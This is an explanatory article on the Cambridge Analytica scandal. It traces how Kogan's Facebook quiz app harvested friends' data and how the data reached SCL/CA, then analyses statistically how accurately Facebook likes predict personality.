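# The Cambridge Analytica scandal: algorithmic profiling, consent and public trust in automated decisions

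## What was Cambridge Analytica, and what came out in 2018?

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that sold predictions about individual voters to election campaigns. It operated from 2013 to 2018, mostly out of London, and worked for Ted Cruz and Donald Trump in the 2016 American presidential race. In March 2018 newspapers in Britain and the United States reported that it had acquired data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. Facebook soon put the number at up to 87 million. Nearly all of the profiles belonged to people who had never heard of Cambridge Analytica. Within seven weeks of the reports, Facebook's chief executive had testified to Congress and Cambridge Analytica had shut down.

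### The people and the companies

Cambridge Analytica's parent was SCL Group, a British contractor that did political and military work for governments around the world. Alexander Nix ran its small elections division, SCL Elections, and also became chief executive of Cambridge Analytica. He wanted a share of the American market for political data, and Robert Mercer, a hedge-fund billionaire and Republican donor, was willing to invest $15 million. Steve Bannon, who then ran the right-wing news site Breitbart and later worked in Trump's White House, also invested, joined the board and chose the company's name. Most of this comes from the New York Times investigation of March 2018, which The New Daily ran in syndication as *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018). Despite its name, the company had no formal tie to the University of Cambridge.

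Cambridge Analytica was formed in Delaware in December 2013 as a legally separate American firm, but it shared its owners, officers and staff with SCL Elections, which did the work on its contracts. Commissioner Phillips reached that conclusion for the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, in *Opinion of the Commission* in December 2019. The Commission took the facts as its own lawyers stated them, because the company, by then bankrupt, never replied to the charges. It therefore makes sense to treat the two as one business, SCL/CA.

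Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, built the Facebook quiz app that gathered the data. In May 2014 he set up Global Science Research (GSR) to supply that data and the personality scores he derived from it. Christopher Wylie, a young Canadian who had helped to found Cambridge Analytica, brought Kogan in, left the firm in late 2014 and later became the whistleblower. However, Facebook said that Kogan had also passed data to Wylie's own company, and SCL/CA said that Wylie had left to start a competitor. AggregateIQ, a small Canadian firm, wrote campaign software for SCL and also worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union.

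### From the first report to the closure

Some Facebook employees distrusted Cambridge Analytica before any newspaper wrote about its data. In September 2015, employees in the political advertising group, who had described the firm as a "sketchy (to say the least) data modeling company", asked for an investigation into whether it was copying user data without authority. This account, and much of what is known about the next two years, comes from the *Complaint* (2019) in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, accused Facebook of misleading its investors.

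On 11 December 2015 the Guardian reported that Kogan had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and turned it into personality profiles for Cambridge Analytica to use in American elections. The firm's client at the time was Ted Cruz, a Texas senator seeking the Republican nomination. His campaign paid the firm more than $5.8 million in all, according to election records cited in The Texas Tribune (2018).

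A Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica the same day, and within days both confirmed that Kogan had given the company personality scores. The employee concluded that this broke Facebook's rules for app developers, and told Cambridge Analytica to delete the scores and Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica replied that it had done so. In June 2016, Kogan signed a certificate admitting that he had also handed over names, birthdays, locations and some page likes, which contradicted what he and Cambridge Analytica had told Facebook six months earlier. Cambridge Analytica did not sign a similar certificate until April 2017. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, more than 30 Facebook employees, some of them senior managers, learned that the transfer had broken the rules. Facebook did not announce the violation, and in March 2017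 its press office was still telling reporters that its investigation had "not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing".

A year later Facebook learned that the Times and the Guardian's group were about to publish. (The Observer, which ran the British report, was then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper.) Facebook made its own announcement before they did, after the stock market closed on Friday 16 March 2018. *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (Grewal, 2018) announced that Facebook was suspending the firm, its parent, Kogan and Wylie because of new reports that some of the data still existed.

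The newspapers published the next day. Wylie spoke on the record, and the Times had emails, company documents and a sample of the raw profile data. A former employee told the paper that hundreds of gigabytes of the data were still on Cambridge Analytica's servers. The month before, Nix had told a British parliamentary committee that the company had no Facebook data. The company now admitted it had acquired the data, but blamed Kogan for breaking the rules and said it had deleted everything two years earlier. Facebook's position was hard to follow. Grewal, one of its senior lawyers, told the Times that the affair was "a scam – and a fraud", but he added a note to his announcement saying it was "completely false" to call this a data breach, because the app's users had agreed to share their information and nobody had hacked anything.

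Two days after that, Channel 4 News, a British television programme, began to broadcast film of Nix and his colleagues that its reporters had shot in secret while posing as agents for a possible client. In the film, they discussed bribes, former spies, fake identity papers and sex workers, and claimed to have run all of Trump's digital campaign. Cambridge Analytica's board suspended Nix on 20 March. Facebook's shares fell nearly 7%, from $185.09 to $172.56, on the first day of trading after the reports, and ended the week at $159.39.

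The Times had reported more than 50 million profiles. On 4 April, near the end of a long post titled *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, Facebook's chief technology officer wrote that the firm might have improperly received the information of "up to 87 million people", most of them in the United States (Schroepfer, 2018). Facebook said that it did not know exactly what data the app had shared or how many people it affected. TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* quotes the company calling the figure its best estimate of the maximum.

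Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, testified to the Senate on 10 April and to the House of Representatives the next day. He repeatedly emphasised control, telling the senators that users owned what they posted and had "complete control over who sees it". Shareholders have been suing over that assurance and others ever since. It was still in dispute when the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the latest version of their claim in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

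Cambridge Analytica (2018) announced on 2 May that it was ending all operations and that its British companies had filed for insolvency. It denied wrongdoing. According to DW's *Cambridge Analytica shuts down*, the company said that its activities were legal and common in online advertising, and that a "siege of media coverage" had driven away nearly all of its customers and suppliers.

### Why 2018 and not 2015?

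Much of the central story was already public in December 2015, including the academic, the app, the friends' data, the personality profiles and the scale, but it attracted little attention. Leswing (2015), in *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon*, presented it as a story about an unusual campaign tool from a little-known data company. In Mother Jones' *Don't Blame Ted Cruz for Facebook's Sins* (2015), the columnist Kevin Drum wrote that consumer research firms did this kind of thing all the time, so there was "not really any big news here". If anyone was at fault, he argued, it was Facebook, which knew that few people ever changed the default settings that left them exposed. Drum's reading of the facts holds up fairly well, though he didn't expect many people to mind.

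The most obvious change was the firm's client. In 2015 the firm worked for one candidate in a crowded primary. By 2018 it had worked for the sitting president, whose victory had surprised most observers, and a story about campaign technique could now pass for an explanation of the result. Facebook's standing had also changed, because it was already under heavy criticism over Russian propaganda and false news on its service.

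The 2018 reports also contained new information. Readers learned that Facebook, which had promised "swift action" in 2015, had confirmed the misuse, accepted the culprits' assurances that the data was gone, and told the people affected nothing for more than two years. At least some of the data still existed. A named witness also spoke publicly, and within days film emerged of Cambridge Analytica's chief executive boasting about dirty tricks.

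It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. The number of people was probably not decisive, because the Guardian had written of tens of millions in 2015, although the Times presented the full scale of the leak as a revelation. Investors' lawyers argue that the concealment mattered at least to their clients. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that shareholders had adequately alleged that the March revelations caused the fall in the share price, which was enough for their suit to continue. According to the court's description in Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), Judge Bumatay, who disagreed in part, thought that the Cambridge Analytica revelations did not show Facebook's statements about user control to be false.

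### Profiling, targeting and deciding

Profiling and microtargeting both appear in coverage of the scandal, but they mean different things. *Profiling* is using data about a person to predict traits, views or behaviour that the person has not stated. For example, a supermarket profiles a shopper when it infers from nappy purchases on a loyalty card that there is a baby at home. *Microtargeting* is sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on their data, as when a party posts a leaflet about school funding to a young family and one about pensions to the retired couple next door.

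Cambridge Analytica advertised *psychographic targeting*, which means choosing a message to fit the recipient's predicted personality. For example, a travel company might advertise the same island by showing a remote cabin to people it predicted were introverts and a crowded beach bar to people it predicted were extraverts. The firm based its scores on the *Big Five*, the standard personality model in psychology, which rates everyone by degree on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Someone who always orders the unfamiliar dish is likely to score high on openness, and someone who phones to say they will be five minutes late is likely to score high on conscientiousness.

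An *algorithmic decision* is a decision about a person that is based entirely or largely on a computer prediction. A common example is a bank turning down a loan because a scoring program rates the applicant a poor risk.

Targeted advertising and automated lending work in the same way. A program compares what is known about one person with what is known about many others and makes a guess, on which somebody then acts. A wrong guess about a holiday advertisement wastes a few seconds, but someone whom a bank wrongly refuses may lose a house. The refused applicant at least knows about the decision and can ask why, whereas someone who scrolls past a political advertisement usually can't tell that a prediction put it there, or what the neighbours saw instead. An advertisement that barely moves any single voter could still matter if it reached millions of them in a close election. Cambridge Analytica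 was in the advertising business and did not decide who got a loan or a job, although its name comes up in arguments about automated decisions of that kind.

### Three accusations in one

The public case against Cambridge Analytica combined three charges: that it took people's data without permission, that its algorithms could read their minds, and that it used this power to swing elections. The Times put them close together near the top of its report, where it said the harvested data led to techniques that "underpinned its work on President Donald Trump's campaign". Much further down, it reported that the firm's executives had given conflicting accounts of whether they used personality data for Trump at all.

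Each charge could be true without the others, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely. The taking of the data is the best documented, with contracts, emails, Kogan's signed certificate and the company's admission. The main remaining dispute is whether the permissions that Facebook's users gave, or that Facebook gave on their behalf, counted as consent.

How accurately Facebook likes predict personality is a scientific question that leaked documents cannot settle. The people best placed to comment in 2018 all had a stake in the answer. Wylie, who had led the team that built the models, called the Facebook data "the saving grace" that let the team deliver them. Nix told Parliament that Kogan's work had been "fruitless", at a time when he was denying that the company held any such data.

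The claim that Cambridge Analytica swung elections began largely as a sales pitch. WHYY's *In hidden-camera exposé, Cambridge Analytica executives boast of role in Trump win* describes undercover footage of executives talking to people they thought were customers. The executives took credit for Trump's victory, which had come down to 40,000 votes in three states. The firm's critics repeated the boast as an accusation, but it is weak evidence, because a narrow margin doesn't prove that any particular contractor was responsible for it.

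## How did one quiz reach up to 87 million people's data?

About 300,000 people installed Aleksandr Kogan's quiz app. Almost everyone else in Facebook's count of 87 million was a friend of someone who had. Until 2015, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends as well as the users themselves, so each paid participant gave the app access to data about a few hundred people who had never seen the quiz.

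### What Facebook let apps read

In 2007 Facebook opened its service to outside developers, who built games, quizzes and music players that people could use with their Facebook accounts. By 2013 there were 41 million of these apps, according to the judgment of Canada's Federal Court of Appeal in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc* (Rennie, 2024).

The apps got their data through Facebook's Graph API. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another and have answered automatically. For example, a music app could request the list of pages a user had liked, and Facebook's servers would send it if the user had given the app permission to see those likes.

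Under the first version of the Graph API, an app could also ask its user for the friend permission, which let it read data about the user's friends. The friends themselves received no request. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc* (2019) gives the most detailed account of how this worked. Friends could keep their data from the app only by switching off apps altogether, opting out of sharing with friends' apps, or limiting the information to a narrower audience than "friends". The opt-out was on a settings page, which warned that people who could see your information "can bring it with them when they use apps".

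In 2009 the Canadian regulator recommended that Facebook stop giving apps any data about people who had not installed them. Facebook instead offered to make apps ask permission for each category of data, and the regulator dropped its call for a ban.

On 30 April 2014 Facebook announced a second version of the Graph API, which removed the friend permission from most apps. The change applied to new apps immediately, but existing apps could keep the permission until May 2015. Kogan's app had been running since November 2013, so it had another year of access. Writing for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Phillips concluded that this made Kogan an appealing partner for SCL/CA, which could not have built a new app with the same access.

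### From a research app to a contract

The app began as a tool of Kogan's university laboratory. Some early participants came through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. An undated screenshot that Kogan later gave to Facebook suggests what they read before logging in. The text said their data would be used "purely for research purposes" and added, "We will never share your data with companies".

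On 6 May 2014, a week after Facebook's announcement, Kogan applied to keep his existing access and to add much more, including religious and political views, education, photos and message threads. He described the app as a research tool for psychologists. Facebook refused the next day because the app did not use the data to improve anything for its users. Although Facebook had just decided that the app was asking for more than it needed, it let the app go on collecting friends' data for a year under the old rules. Rennie thought it significant that Facebook knew of the request and still took no steps to look at what the app was doing with its data.

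On 4 June Kogan's new company, GSR, signed a contract with SCL Elections. GSR agreed to collect profiles of installers and their friends in 11 American states, give each person a personality score, match the profiles to voter records that SCL supplied, and send the matched records back. GSR would keep the original data and license SCL to use it. In late July Kogan deleted a statement in the app's Facebook description that it would not use the data commercially.

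Phillips found that SCL/CA, though a customer, rewrote the app's terms of use, dealt directly with the survey company that supplied participants, and added questions about national security because one of its American clients was interested in the subject.

### The survey and the login screen

SCL/CA and Kogan first ran a small trial to see whether they could match Facebook profiles to real voters. They could, and over the summer of 2014 Qualtrics, a survey company in Utah, recruited Americans for them in four waves. The participants filled in a questionnaire that Kogan used to measure their personality traits. They also answered questions that varied by wave, such as how often they voted, which party they favoured and what they thought about controversial issues.

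The survey then asked participants to log in to Facebook and authorise the app to collect their data. At first, half of them refused. Kogan and SCL/CA responded by adding the assurance that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". This was untrue, because the app collected each installer's Facebook user ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile.

Kogan said in *Written evidence Aleksandr Kogan* that between 200,000 and 300,000 people received three to four dollars each for finishing the survey and authorising the app, and that SCL paid Qualtrics about $800,000 in all. The FTC gave the total cost only as more than $500,000. If Kogan's total is right, SCL/CA paid less than three cents in survey fees for each of its roughly 30 million profiles, whereas paying 30 million people three dollars each would have cost $90 million.

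The deal grew in 2015. In January GSR agreed to supply data on people in the other 39 states, and Verdict reported that SCL paid GSR £230,000 for the later request. In April GSR agreed to hand over the Facebook data that Kogan had used to train his model, and to report which people had liked any of about 500 pages that SCL/CA had chosen. The last transfer took place in May, the month the friend permission ended for older apps.

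### What the app took

For each installer, the app collected:

- name, gender, Facebook user ID, profile and cover pictures, and networks (such as a school or workplace)
- date of birth
- current city, if the person had listed one
- the pages the person had liked
- a list of friends.

The app collected the same data about each friend, except for the friend's own list of friends. The likes were the valuable part because installers had supplied both likes and questionnaire answers. Kogan could work out how the two were related, then estimate scores for friends whose likes he had but who hadn't answered the questionnaire. Names, birth dates and cities linked profiles to voter records.

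Some accounts give a longer list. Leigh Day, a law firm seeking compensation for users, adds email addresses, posts, tagged photos and private messages in *Facebook could face legal claims from a million UK users*. The app collected all of these, but apparently from far fewer people. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, it read posts and messages only where installers had granted that specific permission. Kogan testified that 1,000 to 2,000 people took part in studies that collected messages, and that he did not pass the messages to SCL. The email addresses and photos came from a handful of installers associated with Kogan.

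### Why this was not a hack

Kogan's app requested data through Facebook's official interface, using a permission that Facebook then offered to developers generally, and Facebook's servers supplied it. The app did not have to get past any barrier meant to keep it out, so in that narrow sense Facebook was right to insist in March 2018 that nobody had broken into its systems.

Facebook relied on a contract to limit what developers did with data. Its developer policy told them to request only the data their app needed, to use friends' data only within the app, and never to sell what they obtained. In the Canadian appeal, Facebook and the privacy commissioner agreed that Kogan had broken all of these rules. He was therefore already in breach when he requested the data, before he had sold any of it. But the software could check only whether an installer had granted a permission, not what the developer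 wanted the data for.

A person who read what Kogan told his users might have been able to tell. Facebook required every app to link to a privacy policy and used an automated program to test the links. In March and June 2014 the program found that Kogan's link was broken and warned him, and he fixed it each time. No one at Facebook read the policy. The company told the Canadian regulators that reviewing apps' policies would be "too costly" given how many apps there were.

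### Counting the people

Dividing 87 million people by 300,000 installers gives 290 people per installer, a believable number of Facebook friends, but the national figures look much stranger.

| | Installers | People affected | People per installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | about 300,000 | up to 87 million | 290 |
| United States | 250,000–270,000 | about 70.5 million | 260–280 |
| United Kingdom | 1,040 | at least 1 million | 960 |
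| Canada | 272 | 622,000 | 2,290 |
| Germany | 65 | 309,880 | 4,770 |

All counts of people affected come from Facebook. The American row combines Phillips' figure for installers with the number of people affected reported by TechRadar. The British figures are those reported by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. The ICO noted that Facebook had also given a figure of 1,765 British installers, which would lower the ratio to about 570.

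Each row counts the people who installed the app in that country and the people living there who had a friend anywhere who installed it. Most installers were American, and some of their friends lived abroad, so Germany could have 4,770 people affected per installer without anyone there having that many friends. If each of the 272 Canadian installers had brought in 290 Canadians, the total would be about 79,000, so most of the 622,000 Canadians affected must have been friends of installers in other countries. In Prince Edward Island, the app reached 2,818 people although nobody there installed it.

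The total of 87 million is a maximum, mainly because Facebook had not kept a record of when each person installed the app. Facebook (2018) told two committees of the German parliament that it therefore had to count everyone who had ever installed the app, plus anyone who might have been an installer's friend at any point between November 2013, when the app went live, and May 2015, when its access to friends' data ended. So the total would include someone who befriended an installer months after the app had read that installer's friends. The FTC gave a lower figure of 50 to 65 million friends.

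Kogan also objected to the count on the grounds that an earlier version of the app, called GSR App, had collected the data. BNN Bloomberg reported his claim that only a few hundred people used the later version, which was the one named "thisisyourdigitallife". This seems to be mostly a dispute about names, since the FTC treated the two as one app. Kogan said that about 30 million personality profiles went to SCL.

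The 30 million are the people whose data or scores reached SCL/CA, not all those whose data the app may have collected, who number up to 87 million. The ICO described the 30 million as registered American voters, and found that the deliveries began with about 2.1 million of them in autumn 2014. SCL/CA was paying for data on American voters and had little use for a profile it could not match by name, date of birth and location to someone in its own files. This matching would have excluded most teenagers, people who had not registered to vote and people who used a nickname on Facebook. An inventory from September 2015 lists personality data, page likes and a map of friendships, each covering 30 million individuals.

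For a Facebook user in Manchester or Toronto, it is therefore most likely that Kogan obtained their data and SCL/CA did not. Facebook told the Canadian regulators that all the available evidence suggested SCL had received only Americans' data, but the regulators replied that there was "no assurance" that Canadians' data had not been shared with SCL.

### Where the copies went

Kogan and GSR also shared data, or scores derived from it, with the University of Cambridge, a neuroscience laboratory at the University of Toronto, and Christopher Wylie's company Eunoia Technologies. Like SCL/CA, Eunoia received material on the 30 million voters.

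Cambridge Analytica confirmed to Facebook in writing on 18 January 2016 that it had deleted the data. The Toronto laboratory and Eunoia certified deletion that summer, after Kogan. On 3 April 2017, Alexander Nix signed a certificate for SCL stating that the company had "permanently deleted and destroyed" all the data from active and backup storage.

The ICO later used emails and interviews with former employees to reconstruct what had happened inside the company. In early 2016 staff searched the servers for keywords and deleted what they found. In April 2017, around the time Nix signed the certificate, they ran scripts to remove further data from linked databases and backup files, including a database called "kogan_import". The January 2016 assurance was wrong, because more than a year later the company still had data to delete. The ICO also found that employees were confused about how well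 the deletion had worked.

SCL/CA had merged GSR's data into its much larger database of voters and consumers and used it to calculate new scores, which a search for Kogan's files would not necessarily find. The ICO also found data that appeared to come from GSR and SCL/CA in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, with little sign that anyone had thought about security, although it could not always establish that a given file came from the quiz app. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), others still held the data, or models built from it, in July 2019. The ICO required those it contacted to certify that they had deleted what they held. It could destroy the material it had seized, but for copies elsewhere it relied on the same kind of promise that Facebook had accepted.

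### How unusual was Kogan's app?

Kogan told British MPs in April 2018 that thousands of others had mined Facebook in the same way and that he was just unlucky. He had a point about access, since Facebook was by then preparing to review tens of thousands of apps that had been able to obtain "a large amount of information" before the 2014 change. Facebook never told the Canadian regulators what it meant by "a large amount".

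Canada's Competition Bureau found that some developers kept access to friends' data past the 2015 cutoff, until 2018, according to Bereskin & Parr's *Misleading Privacy Claims Results in $9 Million Dollar Penalty for Facebook*.

It is much harder to say how many developers *misused* the data they collected. Facebook had no record of the apps it had shut down for developers' violations before 2014, according to Research Live's *MPs criticise Facebook for lack of clarity*. It told the Canadian authorities that it had taken about 6 million enforcement actions against apps between 2012 and 2018, but could not say how many concerned privacy. In 2018 it announced that it had suspended 200 apps. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told the UK Parliament (2018) that Facebook had since let some of them back, and that her office could not investigate every app.

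Facebook fought to keep an internal report on its app review sealed, but litigation made it public about five years after the scandal. The report showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had had access to user data, according to *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026), an opinion article critical of the company. That isn't evidence that the developers abused the data, and many may have been making ordinary games. But Facebook's main protection against misuse was a contract, which it would have had trouble enforcing against a developer in North Korea.

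## How accurately can Facebook likes predict personality?

Facebook likes predict personality better than chance, but not by much. If a program uses people's likes to split them into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half, it puts roughly 60 to 65% of them in the correct half, compared with 50% by chance. Likes predict race, sex and political party far more accurately. Psychologists at the University of Cambridge did the best-known research on the subject, and SCL/CA negotiated with them before it settled on Aleksandr Kogan.

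### From a list of likes to a score

David Stillwell, one of those psychologists, owned myPersonality, a Facebook app on which people took psychological tests and volunteered their profile data for research. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) examines how much likes revealed about 58,466 American volunteers.

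The researchers began with a table that had a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked (bands, brands, films, jokes). A cell contained 1 if the volunteer had liked the thing and 0 if not. The volunteers had 170 likes each on average, so more than 99% of the cells contained 0.

A table like that is hard to use directly because two people with very similar tastes may not share a single like. The researchers therefore applied singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique that finds groups of columns that tend to go together. It approximates the table M as UΣVᵀ, where U holds a short row of numbers for each person, V holds one for each like, and Σ ranks the patterns by how much of the table they account for. The researchers kept the 100 strongest patterns, called components, which cut each person's row from 55,814 numbers to 100.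 For example, one component might pick out people who like country singers, pickup trucks and deer hunting. Someone who had liked only the trucks and the hunting would still score fairly high on it.

The next step was regression, which finds the weights that best turn the 100 components into a known answer. For age, the equation was

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where C₁ to C₁₀₀ are a person's components and the computer picks α and the βs to bring the predictions as close as possible to people's real ages. The same equation, with different weights, predicted each personality trait. Here the "known answer" was a score from a 20-question personality questionnaire, which 54,373 of the volunteers had filled in. For attributes with two possible values, such as male or female, the researchers used logistic regression, which gives a probability instead of a number on a scale.

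A model with 100 weights can fit chance patterns in the data, so its accuracy on the people used to fit it is weak evidence of its accuracy on anyone else. Kosinski and colleagues divided their volunteers into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. All of their results are for people whose answers they had not used to fit the model.

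This procedure doesn't require anyone to understand why a like predicts a trait. "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries" were among the best predictors of high intelligence, although the researchers saw no obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users they labelled as gay had liked anything explicitly gay. Predictions for the rest relied on popular pages such as Britney Spears, each of which provided only slight evidence.

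### Good at party, poor at personality

Kosinski and colleagues measured accuracy differently for each kind of attribute. For attributes with two values, they used the AUC (area under the curve), where 50% is no better than chance. For numerical attributes, they used the correlation (*r*) between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rise exactly in line.

| Attribute | Measure | Result |
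|---|---|---|
| Black or white American | AUC | 95% |
| Male or female | AUC | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | AUC | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | AUC | 82% |
| Gay or straight (women) | AUC | 75% |
| Parents separated before the person was 21 | AUC | 60% |
| Age | correlation | 0.75 |
| Openness | correlation | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | correlation | 0.40 |
| Intelligence | correlation | 0.39 |
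| Conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism | correlation | about 0.3 |
| Satisfaction with life | correlation | 0.17 |

An AUC of 85% means that, given one Democrat and one Republican picked at random, the model correctly identifies which is which 85% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model classified 85% of people correctly.

The difference matters most for rare attributes. In the sample, 4.3% of the men counted as gay, based on whom their profiles said they were interested in. Suppose the model's scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, and someone sets the cutoff so that the model is equally good at recognising gay and straight men. An AUC of 88% then means it classifies about 80% of each group correctly. Out of 1,000 men, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men as gay, but also about 194 straight men, so roughly six out of seven flagged men would be straight.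 In a country where such a label is dangerous, the mistakes could be as harmful as the correct guesses, a risk that Kosinski and colleagues also raised.

Personality is much harder to predict than party, partly because a like can come close to declaring a party. Someone who likes Barack Obama's page has more or less said how they vote, but there is no page that extraverts like and introverts don't. Party may also be harder to predict among Facebook users in general than the result suggests, because fewer than one in five volunteers had usable political views on their profile, and people who advertise their politics probably have stronger views than those who keep quiet.

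Another reason is that nobody can observe personality directly. A questionnaire measures it only roughly, and people's answers change from day to day. When volunteers took the openness questions twice, their scores correlated at only 0.50. Predictions from likes correlated with openness scores at 0.43, so Kosinski and colleagues concluded that a person's likes were about as informative about openness as the test itself. That is true in this limited sense, but partly because the test scores were so inconsistent. For the other four traits, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was only about half the correlation between repeated tests.

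The volunteers were also young (25.6 on average), mostly female, and interested enough in personality to take a test for fun. Half of them had 68 likes or fewer. Accuracy rose as the researchers gave the model more likes per person, though each extra like added less than the one before. A model would probably do worse on a 60-year-old voter who had liked a dozen pages.

### What this means for one person, and for a million

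A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a chance of being right. Suppose a program predicts everyone's extraversion, and both the predictions and the true scores follow bell curves (more exactly, they are jointly normal). Take someone whom the program puts in the upper half. The probability that they really belong there is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The formula comes from geometry. If both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the true score can be written as *r* times the prediction plus random noise. Plotting each person by their prediction and their noise gives a cloud of points that looks the same from every direction. People who are above average on both the prediction and the truth fill a wedge of 90° plus arcsin(*r*), so their share of the population is that angle divided by 360°. Half of all people have above-average predictions,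 so doubling this share gives the probability that someone predicted to be above average really is.

For *r* = 0.3 the answer is about 60%, and for *r* = 0.4 it is 63%. Even at 0.56, the highest figure in the well-known studies, it is only 69%. The same formula gives the chance of correctly ranking two random people, so the 2013 model could tell which of two strangers was more open about 64% of the time. (This is close to what an AUC measures, but a little harder, because two random people are often nearly equal in openness and a Democrat and a Republican are always on different sides.)

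For any one person, a personality prediction from likes is only slightly better than a coin toss. A prediction that someone is an introvert, for example, would be wrong about four times in ten, which is probably too often to rely on it when judging that person.

Scores that are useless for judging an individual can still help an advertiser with an audience of a million, who can tolerate hundreds of thousands of errors and doesn't need to know which labels are wrong. At *r* = 0.3, the program would label 500,000 people as extraverts, and just under 300,000 of them would really be in the more extraverted half, compared with 250,000 if the labels were random. Counting the introverts too, the program would put about 97,000 more people in the correct half than chance would. The advertiser could also advertise only to the tenth of people with the highest predicted extraversion, about 71% of whom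 would be more extraverted than average. How much the scores help depends on whether messages that fit people's personalities persuade them any better.

### Did the computer know people better than their friends?

The claim that made this research famous came two years later, in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The study covered 86,220 myPersonality users who had completed a 100-question personality test. Some of their Facebook friends had also answered a short questionnaire about them. The computer's predictions from likes correlated with users' own answers at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for the friends' answers. The researchers estimated that the computer needed about 10 likes to beat a work colleague and about 300 to beat a spouse, although the accuracy figure for spouses came from an earlier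 review of other studies.

These correlations are corrected for measurement error, and the 2013 ones are not. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, to estimate how well the predictions would match the trait if the questionnaire were perfect. Using the retest figure of 0.50, this would raise the 2013 correlation for openness from 0.43 to 0.61 without any change in the model. The correction is legitimate, since a noisy test makes a good prediction look worse than it is. But it means that 0.56 is an estimate of accuracy against an ideal test, so the rise from 2013 to 2015 does not show that the predictions improved.

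One of the paper's peer reviewers, a psychologist, later explained why the result was less alarming than it sounded in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, written for Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests. The computer was more accurate than a friend, but only slightly. The reviewer estimated that, when guessing whether someone is above average, the computer would be correct 78% of the time and a friend 74.5%. Those percentages come from a shortcut that doesn't suit bell-curve scores. The formula above gives 69% and 66%, which slightly strengthens the reviewer's point.

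The reviewer also noted that the computer's predictions and the friends' ratings captured different information. Friends' ratings still correlated with people's own answers at 0.42 after controlling for the computer's predictions, and the computer's predictions correlated with those answers at 0.38 after controlling for the friends' ratings. Both the likes and the questionnaire answers came from the same person. Someone who describes themselves as adventurous on a test may also like pages about mountaineering because they want to be seen that way, whether or not they are adventurous. A friend judges them from the outside, so a friend's rating that matches their self-description less closely is not always less accurate.

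Later reviews found that the usual accuracy was well below 0.56. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, combined earlier studies and found correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Predictions improved when researchers used several kinds of data and added demographic information. Marengo and Montag's *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* (2020) reported an average correlation of 0.34 for Facebook data alone.

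In a broader review, *Digital data and personality*, Hinds and Joinson (2024) found an average correlation of 0.30 across 42 studies of computer prediction. Across 30 samples in which people judged someone's personality, the averages ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. Overall, people did better than computers, the reverse of the 2015 result. The comparison is imperfect because the people and computers judged different individuals from different information, whereas Youyou and colleagues had both judge the same users. It still suggests that the 2015 study shows what a computer can do under very good conditions, with a long questionnaire and plenty of likes, and that most attempts are less accurate.

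### How accurate were the scores that Kogan sold?

SCL/CA originally wanted Stillwell's data. According to Kogan, he introduced Christopher Wylie to Stillwell, who thought about the proposal for a few months and then refused because he had told his users the data was for academic purposes. Kogan, Stillwell and Kosinski offered to supply predictions instead, since Stillwell and Kosinski already had a working model. They asked for $500,000 for their part, and SCL/CA decided this was too much for something with no commercial record. Kogan took over the modelling as well as the data collection.

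His method was broadly the same as the 2013 study's, except that he also applied the model to the installers' friends. GSR could check its predictions only against people who had answered the questionnaire, and most of the 30 million people it scored had not. If the friends differed from the installers, who were willing to take surveys for a few dollars, the predictions could have been less accurate for the friends without anyone knowing.

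After the scandal broke, Kogan told British MPs in April 2018 that it was "scientifically ridiculous" to think his own data was accurate, according to Guernsey Press' *Facebook data in Cambridge Analytica row ‘highly inaccurate’, says academic* (2018). In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), his written statement to the US Senate that June, he wrote that there was "almost no chance" the data could have helped a campaign.

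Kogan gave both legislatures the same statistic: GSR's scores were right about all five traits for around 1% of people, and wrong about all five for around 6%. Whether this is worse than guessing depends on what counts as right, which his written evidence did not explain. The Outline published part of an email in which he put the correlation between predicted and actual scores at around 0.3 for every trait, which the site misinterpreted as "30 percent" accuracy. If GSR had sorted people into two halves on each trait, and the traits were unrelated to one another, a correlation of 0.3 would have made it right about all five for roughly 8% of people and wrong about all five for roughly 1%.

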